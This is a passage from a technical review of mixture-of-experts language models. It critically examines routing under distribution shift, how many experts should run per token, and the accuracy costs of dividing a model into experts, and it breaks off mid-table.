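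A router that chooses different experts hasn't necessarily failed, however. When developers merge several language models into one, the router often picks different experts from those the original model used. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) compared the outputs of the old and new routes on the same input. Their average cosine similarity was between 0.90 and 0.98, even though the new experts produced very different outputs from the ones they replaced. Random routes with the same number of experts in common were 0.11 to 0.15 less similar, so shared experts explain much of the similarity, but not all of it. To tell whether a router has failed, researchers need to measure how its changed choices affect the output, not just count them.

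Similar problems arise when a router chooses between entire language models. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, a 2026 survey, warns that such routers can become less accurate when queries differ from their training sample, and that few studies test for this. It describes a method that trains a router on the mixture of its training domains on which it performs worst. The method's guarantee covers new proportions of those domains, but not new domains.

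### Borrowing routes from similar cases

One remedy is to record which routes worked well on earlier inputs. *Routing by Analogy* (Lyu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called kNN-MoE, after the k-nearest-neighbours method. The method leaves all the model's parameters unchanged and needs a set of reference questions with known answers.

To build the memory, kNN-MoE runs the model on the reference data. For each token and each mixture layer, it stores the router's input k and an improved set of scores v. To compute v, it starts with the router's own scores and takes one gradient step that makes the correct next token more likely.

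When a new input x reaches the router, kNN-MoE finds the stored input closest to it and measures their similarity,

λ = exp(−γ · ‖x − k‖²),

which is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as the distance grows. The constant γ sets how fast it falls. The final scores are

(1 − λ) · r + λ · v,

where r stands for the router's scores for x. Suppose that r is (2, 1, 0), v is (1, 3, 0) and the model runs one expert. With λ = 0.8 the final scores are (1.2, 2.6, 0), so the model switches to the second expert. With λ = 0.1 they are (1.9, 1.2, 0), and the router's original choice stands. The method therefore falls back on the original router when the memory contains nothing similar.

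Lyu and colleagues tested three language models on six benchmarks, including medical exams, graduate-level science and programming. The table gives the percentage of all questions answered correctly:

| Model | Original router | Router retrained on the reference data | kNN-MoE | Whole model fine-tuned on the reference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 26.82 | 25.41 | 27.53 | 27.26 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43.27 | 40.09 | 43.88 | 43.85 |
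| Qwen3-30B | 52.93 | 52.27 | 53.66 | 56.44 |

The gains over the original router are statistically significant but small (0.6 to 0.7 points). Retraining the router on the same data made all three models worse. Lyu and colleagues suspect overfitting, which a memory may avoid because it changes routes only near the stored cases.

They expected the method to help most on questions unfamiliar to the router, and took high model perplexity on a question as a sign of this. On the medical exam USMLE, OLMoE gained 6.3 points on the highest-perplexity third of the questions and lost 1.1 points on the lowest-perplexity third. But on SuperGPQA, which supplies about half of all the test questions, it gained only 0.2 points on the highest-perplexity third. High perplexity may also just mean that a question is difficult.

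Of the three remedies discussed here, kNN-MoE is the only one that tries to improve the selection itself, but it isn't clear how much the improved scores contribute. The researchers found little difference between one, three and ten gradient steps, but they did not report a version with no steps. Some of the gain could therefore come from averaging the router's scores with those of a similar token.

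The bigger limitation is that the reference questions came from the same benchmarks as the test questions, so the experiment shows that a model can adapt its routing to a new domain when given solved examples from that domain. Under a severe shift with no similar examples, λ is close to 0 and the model uses its original router.

### Using more experts when the router is unsure

If the router can't identify the best expert, it can reduce the risk of a bad choice by using several. *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (Saliencro, Desai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule called CARE that varies the number of experts from token to token. The experts are small sets of extra parameters added to a frozen language model, with 16 at each point where they are used.

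CARE adds experts in descending order of router weight until their combined weight reaches a threshold τ. With τ = 0.8, it runs two experts when the weights are 0.7, 0.2, 0.06 and 0.04, and four when they are 0.3, 0.25, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. If these experts' outputs differ strongly, CARE adds up to two more, within a limit of eight. The researchers set τ on separate data so that CARE averages four experts per token, matching the fixed rule they compare it with.

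On ordinary test data, CARE answered 53.7% of questions correctly and the fixed rule 52.8%. On shifted data, CARE answered 53.1% correctly and the fixed rule 50.3%. The shift lowered CARE's accuracy by 0.6 percentage points and the fixed rule's by 2.5.

There is reason to be careful with this result. The shifted data consisted of "harder and/or more ambiguous inputs" from the same domains, which the paper elsewhere calls "harder-and-flatter". If flatness refers to the router's weights, the researchers chose test data with the property that CARE responds to.

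It is also unclear whether computation stays equal on shifted data. Saliencro and colleagues attribute the gain to CARE running more experts on shifted inputs, because these inputs flatten the router's weights. With an unchanged threshold, this would push the average above four experts per token. Their results already show the average varying between domains, with 3.6 on general-knowledge questions and 4.6 on mathematics. To keep it at four on shifted data, they would have to reset the threshold using a sample from the new conditions.

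The paper's tables also contain an odd pattern. One baseline, DoRA, scores exactly 0.6 points above another, LoRA, in 24 comparisons, which cover the same eight benchmarks with each of two language models and eight further benchmarks. Separate measurements would almost never give the same difference 24 times. Other researchers should replicate the results before anyone relies on the 2.8-point advantage.

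Even if the advantage is real, CARE leaves the ranking of the experts unchanged, so the router is no better at recognising regimes. CARE hedges by averaging the outputs of several experts, which helps if the right expert is ranked near the top and its output is still useful after averaging.

### Making wrong choices less costly

In *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, Teng, Li and Wen (2026) change the experts instead. They argue that experts outside the router's first choices get less useful training, so a routing error does more damage than necessary. Their method, DRMoET, is meant to give the highest-loss experts in each layer extra weight during training.

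For each expert i, the method calculates an attributed loss ℓ_i. This is the average over all tokens of the prediction loss, multiplied by the expert's router weight and the size of its output. Tokens that don't use the expert count as zero. The method then updates a weight μ_i for each expert,

μ_i ← softmax(μ_i + η · ℓ_i),

using a running average of ℓ_i, and trains the model to reduce Σ μ_i ℓ_i. The constant η determines how strongly the weights favour experts with high losses.

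To simulate routing errors, Teng and colleagues forced each token to use experts from the middle of the router's ranking instead of the top. This is the effect on the loss per token:

| Training | Normal routing | Forced misrouting | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.187 | 7.249 | 4.062 |
| DRMoET | 3.182 | 7.071 | 3.889 |

DRMoET made the experts slightly better at each other's work and reduced the damage from misrouting by 4.3%, but the misrouted model is still practically useless. Its perplexity rises from about 24 to about 1,180, compared with about 1,410 after standard training.

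The out-of-distribution test used 4.2 million tokens from six families of benchmarks that were not part of training. The average loss was 3.157 with DRMoET and 3.151 with standard training, so DRMoET did not help overall. It did narrow the gap between the experts with the highest and lowest losses, from 1.018 to 0.947. DRMoET's clearest benefit was on ordinary benchmarks, where it raised the larger model's average from 66.3% to 67.7%.

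The update rule may explain why the effect on misrouting is so small. With η = 0.001, the best setting for the smaller model, an expert whose attributed loss is 10 higher than another's gets only about 1% more weight. The method then treats all experts almost equally, so its benefits may come from something else, such as the size of the experts' outputs, which also affects how much each token counts. When Teng and colleagues left this factor out, the gain on five benchmarks fell from 1.7 points to 0.4.

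If experts were trained on one another's inputs until each could handle every regime, a wrong choice by the router would do no harm. But the experts would then be interchangeable, and each would again be exposed to the interference that separate experts are supposed to prevent.

DRMoET doesn't seem to go far in that direction. The busiest third of experts got 0.4% worse and the middle third got 0.7% better, which is a slight levelling. But specialisation increased by two measures. The statistical association between experts and six broad types of task rose by 12.9%, and the experts' advantage on their preferred type rose by 30.2%. These types are domains rather than regimes, though, and the percentages are relative changes, so even a large increase could start from a very low level.

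### When no expert fits

All three remedies assume that some expert, or some mixture of experts, can handle the input. That assumption fails when the first ferry passengers appear in the journey data. Any weighted average of the walking and cycling experts' predictions lies between 4 and 12 minutes per kilometre, so no choice of weights can give the right answer for a ferry that takes 2 minutes per kilometre. If the ferry takes 6, a weighted average could match it only by coincidence.

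When no expert fits an input, the best the system can do is detect this, and router weights are poorly suited to that. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same weights as scores of −8, −9 and −10. If low scores mean that no expert fits, the softmax removes that information. A linear router can even give the top expert more weight when an input is unfamiliar. For example, doubling an input with scores of 2, 1 and 0 changes them to 4, 2 and 0, which raises the first expert's weight from 0.67 to 0.87. Many language models limit this scaling effect by rescaling the router's input.

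The experts don't usually flag misrouted inputs either. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) describes how a router might send a text full of technical vocabulary to a computer-science expert even though the text is about something else. The expert then continues the text fluently, because it has no mechanism for signalling that the input lies outside its competence. This argument is conceptual, not experimental, but the standard design does lack such a mechanism.

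Saliencro and colleagues measured whether uncertainty reveals shifted inputs. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen shifted input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The spread of the router's weights scored 0.640 in one of their tables and 0.651 in others. Disagreement between the selected experts scored 0.668, both alone and combined with the spread. Even at 0.668, the shifted input would get the lower uncertainty score in about a third of such pairs.

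The doubts about the paper's figures apply here too. Also, its shifted data contained harder inputs from known domains rather than inputs from a regime no expert had learned. A direct test would leave one regime out of training and check whether the score separates that regime's inputs from the rest.

Disagreement between experts is also an imperfect warning of routing errors. Specialised experts should disagree outside their own regimes, as the walking and cycling experts do on every journey, so a different answer from a second expert may only mean that the second expert is unsuited to that input. Experts that have learned much the same thing can also agree on a wrong answer. Training that makes experts more alike could therefore make routing errors less harmful but harder to detect.

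An absolute measure of fit would be more useful than the router's relative weights. kNN-MoE has such a measure, the similarity λ, which is close to 0 when an input resembles nothing in the memory. Lyu and colleagues use λ only to return to the original router, but a system could instead decline to answer or pass the input to a general model. A system that relied on λ would still miss a new rule that applies to familiar-looking inputs.

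In that case only the outcome can reveal the problem. A system that predicts movement, such as COMET, soon observes what happened and can check whether any of its mechanisms predicted it. If the errors of all the mechanisms stay high, a better router won't help, and the system needs a new expert.

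## How many experts should work on each input?

Most sparse language models run the same small number of experts for every token. *Rethinking Convergence in MoE Training* (2026), a theoretical study, notes that designers usually choose this number by trial and error. Running fewer experts saves computation, but an input that combines several rules might need more of them, since each rule may have its own expert.

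### Puzzles with several rules at once

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Generalization* using SRAVEN, a symbolic version of the matrix puzzles in intelligence tests. The model receives eight panels of a three-by-three grid and has to work out the ninth. Each panel is a list of M numbers, and each position in the list follows its own rule. For example, one number might go up by 1 from panel to panel while another stays the same along each row. The rules come from a set of eight, and a larger M makes the puzzle harder.

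The researchers trained transformers from scratch with eight experts in each mixture layer, varying M and the number k of experts that run. They held out 25% of the rule combinations for the OOD test, so the models had seen the rules in training but not in those combinations.

Top-1 routing had the lowest out-of-distribution accuracy at every difficulty. Top-2 routing did about as well as routing to more experts on easy puzzles, but worse on harder ones. For puzzles with four or more rules, the best number of experts per input rose roughly in line with the number of rules. Zhao and colleagues hypothesise that each expert may specialise in particular rules.

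Top-1 routing may have done poorly simply because its router was never trained. In the researchers' published code, the router selects the experts before applying the softmax, so a top-1 router gets no training signal from the prediction error. It could have learned only if some other loss trained it.

This flaw doesn't affect the comparison between two experts and more than two, but differences in computation do. Zhao and colleagues changed only k and trained every model for the same number of iterations, so a model with k = 8 did four times as much expert computation as one with k = 2. Each expert also trained on more data as k increased. At k = 8 each of the eight experts processes every token, while at k = 2 each processes a quarter of them if the router uses all eight equally. The gains could come from any of these differences.

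The scoring also exaggerates differences on hard puzzles, because an answer counts only if all M numbers are right. Suppose one model gets each number right 95% of the time and another 90%, with independent errors. With two rules they solve 90% and 81% of the puzzles, but with eight they solve 66% and 43%. The gap between settings would widen with M even if the models' accuracy on single numbers stayed the same. But this doesn't explain why the best k changed.

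In the appendix, Zhao and colleagues describe the gains from extra experts as "marginal" with ordinary attention. The gains were much larger with HYLA, a type of attention designed to encourage composition, although HYLA didn't help on puzzles with two rules. The benefit of running more experts therefore depended heavily on the type of attention, even though the attention layers contain no experts.

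### Where the theoretical optimum comes from

Zhao and colleagues also argue theoretically that the best k lies between one expert and all of them, because it balances two kinds of error. Approximation error, which remains because the model can't represent the right answer, falls as k rises. Estimation error, which arises because the model learns from a limited sample, rises with k in their bound.

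Let N be the number of tasks in the data, T the total number of experts and m the number of training examples. The researchers assume that the active experts share the N² pairs of tasks evenly, which makes the approximation error proportional to N²/k. The estimation error depends on how many sets of experts the router can choose from. There are at most T^k such sets, and the logarithm of that number is k log T. If d_N measures the complexity of the router, and we drop the parts that don't involve k, the total is

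N²/k + 2√(k · N · d_N · log T / m).

An additional expert lowers the first term by about N²/k² and raises the second by about √(N · d_N · log T / (m · k)). The total is smallest where these are equal, at

k = N · (m / (d_N · log T))^(1/3).

The best k is then proportional to the number of tasks, and it doubles with eight times as much data. For T = 64, N = 4 and m = 27 · d_N · log T, the best k is 12. This gives a total error of 4.0, compared with 16.8 for one expert and 6.4 for all 64. The units are arbitrary because the size of the approximation error is unknown. With enough data, the formula gives a k above T, and running every expert is best.

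But the optimum depends on the bound T^k, which can greatly overestimate the number of ways to choose k of the T experts. With eight experts, there are 8 ways to choose one, 70 ways to choose four and one way to choose all eight, while the bound gives 8, 4,096 and about 16.8 million. A router that runs every expert has no selection to learn, so with the exact count the second term is zero at k = T, where the first term is also smallest. In the example, the total at k = 64 would fall from 6.4 to 0.25. The two errors therefore give no reason to run fewer than all the experts, unless a penalty for computation is added to them.

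The bound is also barely relevant to the puzzle experiment. It assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover combinations missing from the training data. Its N is the number of tasks in the data, whereas the experiment always used eight rules and varied how many appeared in each puzzle.

### Changing the number of experts after training

Zhao and colleagues next varied the number of experts in already trained language models. They used Skill-Mix, a test in which a model writes a short text on a given topic that demonstrates several linguistic skills at once. GPT-4 graded the texts, giving one point for each skill demonstrated and one each for keeping to the topic, making sense and staying within a sentence limit.

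These are some of the results for Mixtral 8×7B, which normally runs two experts per token:

| Experts per token | One skill: full marks | One skill: skill shown, at most one other point lost | Four skills: full marks | Four skills: skill fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
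| 6 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |

The skill fraction is the share of skills that the text demonstrates, or zero if the text loses any of the other three points. Zhao and colleagues conclude from the zeros in the second row that two experts are too few for four skills, and that four or five are best.

There are too few trials to support this conclusion. The reported error margins are consistent with five trials per cell, so a score of 0.20 would mean one success. With four skills, the model earned full marks in none of five trials using two experts and in one of five using four. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five trials, and even a 45% success rate is compatible with five failures.

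The skill fraction differs by more than chance would easily explain, but it may not measure skill. With two experts and three skills, all five texts demonstrated every skill, yet the skill fraction was zero because each text lost a point for something else. The sentence limit also gets looser as the number of skills grows. This might explain why the model with three experts scored 0 on one skill and 0.60 on four, which would otherwise be strange. The rows for three and eight experts are also identical at every difficulty and on every measure, so one may be a copying error.

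In the clearest result, adding one expert cut the number of full marks on the easiest task from five out of five to none. If the two settings were equally good, a split this complete would occur less than 1% of the time. The drop probably reflects how Mixtral was trained. Its later layers learned to work with the weighted output of two experts, and a third expert changes that output. In the three-expert example at the start, going from two experts to three moved the result from 12.7 to 15.1, even though the input and the experts stayed the same.

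DBRX, which normally runs 4 of its 16 experts, was less fragile. With any number of experts from 3 to 16, it earned full marks on one skill in at least four of five trials. On four skills, its skill fraction was 0.40 at the normal setting, 0.65 with seven experts, 0.70 with fourteen and 0.25 with sixteen. A few extra experts may help modestly, but with so many settings tested, the best one will look good partly by luck.

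A test of this size can suggest that a trained model is sensitive to a change in k. To find out how many experts a task needs, researchers would have to train a separate model for each k, as Zhao and colleagues did with the puzzles.

### Active experts and active computation

*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a model's capacity in terms of its number of parameters and its computation per example. In a mixture layer, the number of parameters depends on the total number of experts, while the computation depends on how many of them run. Both also depend on the size of each expert, so a model can run more experts without doing more computation if the experts are smaller.

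In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained language models of three widths, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 of them active per token. Every model trained on the same 125 billion tokens. In this design, doubling the width makes each expert four times as large, so two experts in the wider model contain as many parameters as eight in the narrower one.

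Changing k made almost no difference when the number of active parameters stayed the same. When the width stayed the same instead, a larger k meant more computation, and models with a larger k did better on mathematical problems, even compared with models that had the same training loss. This suggests that Zhao and colleagues' extra experts may have helped mainly by adding computation.

The studies by Nakamura and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues don't settle how many experts should work on each input. The first used standard benchmarks and did not hold out combinations of known rules. The second held out combinations but did not control for computation. An experiment that did both could compare a model that uses eight experts per input with one that uses two experts four times as large, testing both on unseen combinations.

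### What a larger pool of experts adds

A designer can also add experts while keeping fixed the number that run on each token. This lets the model store more with little extra computation per token. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mixture of Parrots* that adding experts helps memorisation more than reasoning, and they prove a version of each part of this claim for single-layer transformers with top-1 routing.

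For memorisation, they consider n random inputs with arbitrary labels. A router can divide the inputs among K experts, each of which stores about n/K labels. If m is now the width of the model, the router needs K · m parameters, so the number of active parameters is roughly

n/K + K · m,

apart from logarithmic factors. With a million inputs and a width of 100, a model with 100 experts needs about 20,000 active parameters. A dense (monolithic) model needs about a million. The labels follow no rule, so any even division of the inputs will do. A mixture can therefore benefit greatly from more experts without any of them having learned a regime.

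For reasoning, they use the task of deciding whether a graph has a path of exactly two steps from a start to a destination, given all the connections between its points. Such a path exists if some point connects to both the start and the destination. In the worst case, the model has to check every possible midpoint, and no summary much shorter than a full list of the connections is enough.

In a one-layer transformer, attention gathers this information and passes it to the expert as a vector of limited width. With 1,000 possible midpoints, the vector must carry about 1,000 bits. If each number in it holds 10 bits, it needs on the order of 100 numbers. Adding more experts doesn't help, because an expert can't recover information that never reached it.

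Jelassi and colleagues then compare models with equal total parameters. If a dense model of width w has about w² parameters, a mixture with K experts can only have a width of w/√K. With 64 experts, the mixture is an eighth as wide as the dense model, and with enough experts its vector becomes too narrow for the task.

This argument is sometimes less relevant to the choice of k than it appears. The proof places no restriction on what happens after attention, so it would apply equally if all the experts ran. It also assumes that the whole model becomes narrower as the number of experts grows, but designers can keep the model's width and shrink only the experts. Finally, the proof doesn't cover models with several layers, which can gather the information in stages.

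The experiments support the same conclusion, however. On a synthetic shortest-path task, accuracy rose with the width of a dense model but not with the number of experts. When the models had to memorise a phone book, mixtures matched dense models with the same total number of parameters while using much less computation. Jelassi and colleagues also trained models on 65 billion tokens of real text. Mixtures roughly matched dense models with the same total number of parameters on factual questions but did worse on mathematics and common sense.

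Nakamura and colleagues found that too many experts could harm mathematical performance. As they added experts with k and the width fixed, training loss kept falling and scores improved on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. But scores on the mathematical benchmarks GSM8K and GSM-Plus first rose and then fell. Neither further training with reinforcement learning nor a majority vote over 128 attempts per problem removed this pattern. Changing the learning rate and the starting parameters produced similar gaps between training loss and mathematical performance, so sparsity is not the only possible cause.

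Their explanation involves the amount of data per parameter. Accuracy on mathematics peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, active or not. With 125 billion tokens, that is 6.25 billion parameters. Adding experts also leaves less data for each one. If two experts run per token and the router uses all of them equally, each expert trains on 31 billion tokens when there are 8 experts, but on only 1 billion when there are 256. A billion tokens may be enough for an expert to store facts but too few for it to learn a procedure.

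The line between memory and reasoning tasks is not firm, though. Nakamura and colleagues count HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text, as a memory task, while Jelassi and colleagues count it as common-sense reasoning. The two papers' results on it are compatible because they hold different things constant. More experts can improve a mixture when active computation is fixed, and the mixture can still do worse than a dense model that has the same total number of parameters and uses all of them on every token.

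### When fewer experts filter out noise

So far, the main reason to run few experts has been to save compute. Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026) give another reason in *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*: an expert can ignore the noise in features it doesn't use.

In their model, the input features form separate blocks. Each example has a signal in only one block, but every block contains noise. A dense linear model reads all the blocks, while each expert reads only its own, and both designs have the same total number of parameters.

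In an example with four equally common blocks of one feature each, the signal has variance 1, the noise has variance 0.25, and the correct output equals the signal. The best expert multiplies its feature by 0.8 and has an expected squared error of 0.2. The best dense model multiplies every feature by 0.5, because a larger factor would let in too much noise from the three empty blocks, and its error is 0.5. Without noise, both errors would be zero. The expert has no extra capacity, so its advantage comes from ignoring the empty blocks.

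All of this requires correct routing. An expert that receives the wrong example picks up only noise and misses the signal, which gives an error of 1.16. If routing mistakes are random, the experts lose their advantage over the dense model once the router is wrong 31% of the time. Sun, Nittala and Burkholz prove that nearly perfect routing is possible in their setting with enough data. They also note that a disturbance large enough to cause misrouting can make the dense model better.

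Their experiments only partly support the idea. In one, they trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of T5-small, a small language model, then added strong noise to that activity. On three of four datasets, accuracy fell by 7.7% to 8.6% with routed experts and by 9.3% to 10.6% with the best single classifier. On the fourth, a set of news articles, accuracy fell by 7.8% with the experts but by less with all three single classifiers, the best of which lost 3.9%.

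The difference was larger between two image models. Both scored between 84% and 85% on clean images, but under the strongest noise the mixture-of-experts model was right 59.7% of the time and the dense model 46.6%. The mixture-of-experts model also received larger images (384 × 384 pixels rather than 224 × 224) and was trained differently, so we can't tell how much of the 13-point gap is due to the experts.

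In a cleaner test on artificial data, the researchers gradually mixed the blocks by adding an unwanted signal to every feature, and used oracle routing to isolate the effect of the experts. The experts stayed 9 to 10 percentage points ahead of the dense classifier throughout, so the benefit doesn't depend on perfectly separate blocks.

### Fitting the results together

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when we look at what each study changed and what it kept the same:

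| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More experts in total | Number and size of active experts | Better factual recall; mathematics improved, then got worse (Nakamura and colleagues) |
| More active experts, so more computation | Total number and size of experts | Better on unseen rule combinations (Zhao and colleagues) |
| More active experts | Active parameters | Almost no difference on standard benchmarks (Nakamura and colleagues) |
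| Each prediction uses one block of features instead of all | Total parameters | Less error from noise if the routing is right (Sun, Nittala and Burkholz) |

The noise example also suggests why the best k might follow the number of rules in an input. Suppose that two of the four blocks now contain a signal, the correct output is the sum of the two signals, and the model adds the outputs of the experts it runs. If the router always ranks the two relevant experts first, the errors are as follows:

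| Experts that run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.72 |

A single expert misses one of the two signals, while a third and fourth only add noise. The best k therefore equals the number of signals, as in the puzzle results, and here it does not depend on the amount of computation or on a loose count of the router's options. The example assumes that the experts' contributions are summed directly. The usual weights, which sum to 1, would shrink both signals unless the experts or later layers compensated.

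A fixed k is then a compromise whenever inputs differ in how many rules they combine. Methods such as CARE vary k from token to token by adding experts when routing is uncertain. But uncertainty about which expert is right is different from a need for several, since a router can select three experts for an input with high confidence.

### Settings in current models

Language models have become sparser, but many now run more experts per token than Mixtral did:

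| Model | Experts that run per token | Share of experts | Active and total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×7B | 2 of 8 | 25% | 13 of 47 billion |
| DBRX | 4 of 16 | 25% | 132 billion in total |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 12.5% | |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6.25% | About 3 of 30 billion |

Mistral Large 4, which Mistral AI released in October 2026, uses 4.7% of its parameters for each token (49 billion of roughly 1.05 trillion), compared with 28% for Mixtral.

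Using smaller experts lets a designer raise k while running a smaller share of the experts, and it gives the router many more combinations to choose from. If a designer splits each of eight experts into four and runs eight of the 32 pieces instead of two of the original eight, the total and active parameters stay the same, but the number of possible selections rises from 28 to about 10.5 million. The extra selections might help a model represent new combinations, but they also give the router more ways to choose badly.

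The finding that too many experts can harm mathematical performance is compatible with the low share of active parameters in the largest models. Nakamura and colleagues kept the training data at 125 billion tokens and expect the best setting to become sparser as the data grows. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 1.05 trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens.

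## What does the division cost in ordinary accuracy?

Dividing a model into experts can make it less accurate on data like its training data, even if it helps under new conditions. Each expert learns from only part of the data, and the router sends some inputs to the wrong expert. If training also requires invariance, it may stop the model from using features that predict well only in the training mix. A monolithic model trained with the same requirement would lose accuracy in the same way.

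### Routing errors

If 90% of the training examples follow y = 2x and the rest follow y = −x, the two rules used earlier, a single line fitted to them has a squared error of 0.81 in training and 6.57 after the proportions flip. With two perfect experts, the output is wrong only when the router picks the wrong expert. It is then off by 3x, an average squared error of 9. If a hard router, which uses one expert per input, errs with probability e in both regimes, the expected squared error is therefore 9e, whatever the proportions of the regimes.

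In training, the experts have a lower error than the single line only if e is below 0.09, but after the flip they have a lower error whenever e is below 0.73. At e = 0.2, the experts' error is 1.8 both in training and after the flip, while the single line's error rises from 0.81 to 6.57.

A router trained on the 90:10 mix is unlikely to err equally often in both regimes, however. Suppose its only cue to the regime is right 80% of the time. When the cue points to B, regime A still has a probability of 0.69, because A is so common. The hard router that makes the fewest mistakes in training therefore ignores the cue and always picks A. A soft router can use the probabilities as weights instead. With perfect experts, the errors are as follows:

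| Model | Error in training | Error after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | 0.81 | 6.57 |
| Hard router that always picks A | 0.90 | 8.10 |
| Hard router that follows the cue | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Soft router, weights fitted to the training mix | 0.67 | 4.66 |
| Soft router, weights fitted to equal shares | 1.44 | 1.44 |

The soft router fitted to the training mix has the lowest training error possible with this cue. A large monolithic network given the cue would learn the same function. After the flip, the router's weights still reflect a mix in which A is common, so its error rises to 4.66. A soft router fitted to equal shares is less accurate in training, but its error stays at 1.44. The trade-off in this example therefore depends on how far the router relies on the regimes' training shares. If somebody measures the new shares and updates the weights, the error returns to 0.67.

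In real models, a routing error can greatly increase the loss. When Teng and colleagues forced a language model to use middle-ranked experts, its loss per token rose by 4.06. If this happened to one token in a hundred and did not affect the others, the average loss would rise by about 0.04 and perplexity by about 4%. A router's own mistakes are probably less harmful, because in Yoon and colleagues' experiment the choice of experts in the last layer hardly mattered for most tokens.

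### Less data for each expert

Now suppose that routing is perfect but the experts must learn their rules from n noisy examples. Each example has d uncorrelated features with variance 1, and the noise has variance σ². A linear model fitted to n examples has an extra expected error of about σ²d/n, provided that n is much larger than d. Expert A gets 0.9n examples and expert B gets 0.1n, so the average extra error in the training mix is

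0.9 · σ²d/(0.9n) + 0.1 · σ²d/(0.1n) = 2σ²d/n.

This is twice what a single model pays. The proportions cancel because the less accurate expert handles fewer inputs. After the flip they no longer cancel:

0.1 · σ²d/(0.9n) + 0.9 · σ²d/(0.1n) ≈ 9.1σ²d/n.

The expert trained on a tenth of the data now handles nine tenths of the inputs. With ten features, a noise variance of 1 and 1,000 examples, this raises the extra error from 0.02 to 0.091.

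It may seem to follow that scarce data makes experts worse after a flip. But the single model also gets worse, because it follows neither rule exactly. Let δ² be the sum of the squared differences between the two rules' coefficients. The single model's misfit is 0.09δ² in training and 0.73δ² after the flip. If the misfit is small compared with the noise, the experts do better than the single model when

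n > 11.1 · σ²d/δ².

This threshold is the same in both mixes, about 1,100 examples when δ² = 0.1 and the other values are unchanged. With only 500 examples, the experts have an error of 0.040 in training and 0.182 after the flip, compared with 0.029 and 0.093 for the single model. In this setting, experts are less accurate than the single model in both conditions until they have enough data, then more accurate in both, so scarce data alone doesn't create a trade-off between the conditions. The flip only makes the difference larger.

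The threshold also depends on how much the rules differ. Splitting the data between two nearly identical rules wastes much of it. The largest models of Gururangan and colleagues, which had one expert per domain of text, show a similar pattern. Compared with a single model, the expert for computer-science papers lowered perplexity from 13.5 to 12.2, and the one for product reviews lowered it from 14.0 to 12.6. But perplexity rose from 13.8 to 14.6 on general web text, from 12.5 to 13.3 on one news collection and from 28.4 to 30.6 on Reddit comments.

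Gururangan and colleagues think that these three domains (Reddit, the news collection and web text) overlap with others, so they benefit from shared parameters. Another possible explanation for Reddit and the news collection is that the single model saw more of their text than the experts did. They make up 34% and 20% of the corpus, so this would be true if the single model sampled text in proportion to the corpus, because the experts' training gave every domain an equal share of 12.5%. That explanation doesn't work for web text, which makes up only 9% of the corpus, so web text is the clearest evidence that separation itself can reduce accuracy.

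A shortage of data may also explain why small sparse models can lose to dense ones. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) compared mixtures with dense language models that had the same number of active parameters. The mixtures lost in every configuration at 10 or 20 million active parameters, but at 50 million or more, even poorly configured mixtures often won. When the researchers trained the two smallest sizes on 20 and 5 times as much data, the results came close to those for 50 million, which suggests that the amount of data matters more than the size of the model.

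A mixture that did well in its first round of training can again be less accurate than a dense model when it must learn a new task from few examples. In *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned models on eight tasks, continuing their training on examples of each task. A mixture with 207 billion parameters averaged 67.4% accuracy, while a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters and similar computation averaged 79.1%. On HellaSwag, fine-tuning raised the dense model's accuracy from 58.4% to 74.1% but lowered the mixture's from 70.5% to 42.2%.

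Each token ran only 2 of the 512 experts in a layer, so each expert saw on average one token in 256. However, Artetxe and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds of model the same way, and they suggest that another procedure, such as training only the experts or only the rest of the model, might suit mixtures better.

### Features that work only in the training mix

In the earlier example with coloured digits, a model that uses colour is right 85% of the time in training, and a model that uses only shape is right 75% of the time. Requiring invariance therefore lowers ordinary accuracy by ten percentage points.

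Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often colour stops being a good guide. Suppose a share q of future images come from a domain where colour indicates the right label only 10% of the time, and the rest resemble the training data. The colour model is right 85 − 75q percent of the time, so the shape model does better once q exceeds 13%. Ignoring a feature that stays useful, such as the fur texture in the earlier example, reduces accuracy in every domain.

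Nguyen and colleagues try to reduce this loss of accuracy by making each expert invariant only within a subset of domains. Routing errors then do more harm, because an expert may rely on a feature that is misleading outside its subset.

### Results in both conditions

The best test would compare a mixture with a monolithic model that has the same total parameters, data and computation, in both familiar and new conditions. The available comparisons fall short of this in different ways.

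Gururangan and colleagues tested the same models on their eight training domains and eight new ones. The models had equal computation per training step, but those with experts had many more parameters in total, with 512 million against 125 million even at the smallest size. The table gives perplexity, so lower is better:

| Model | 125M, training domains | 125M, new domains | 1.3B, training domains | 1.3B, new domains |
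|---|---|---|---|---|
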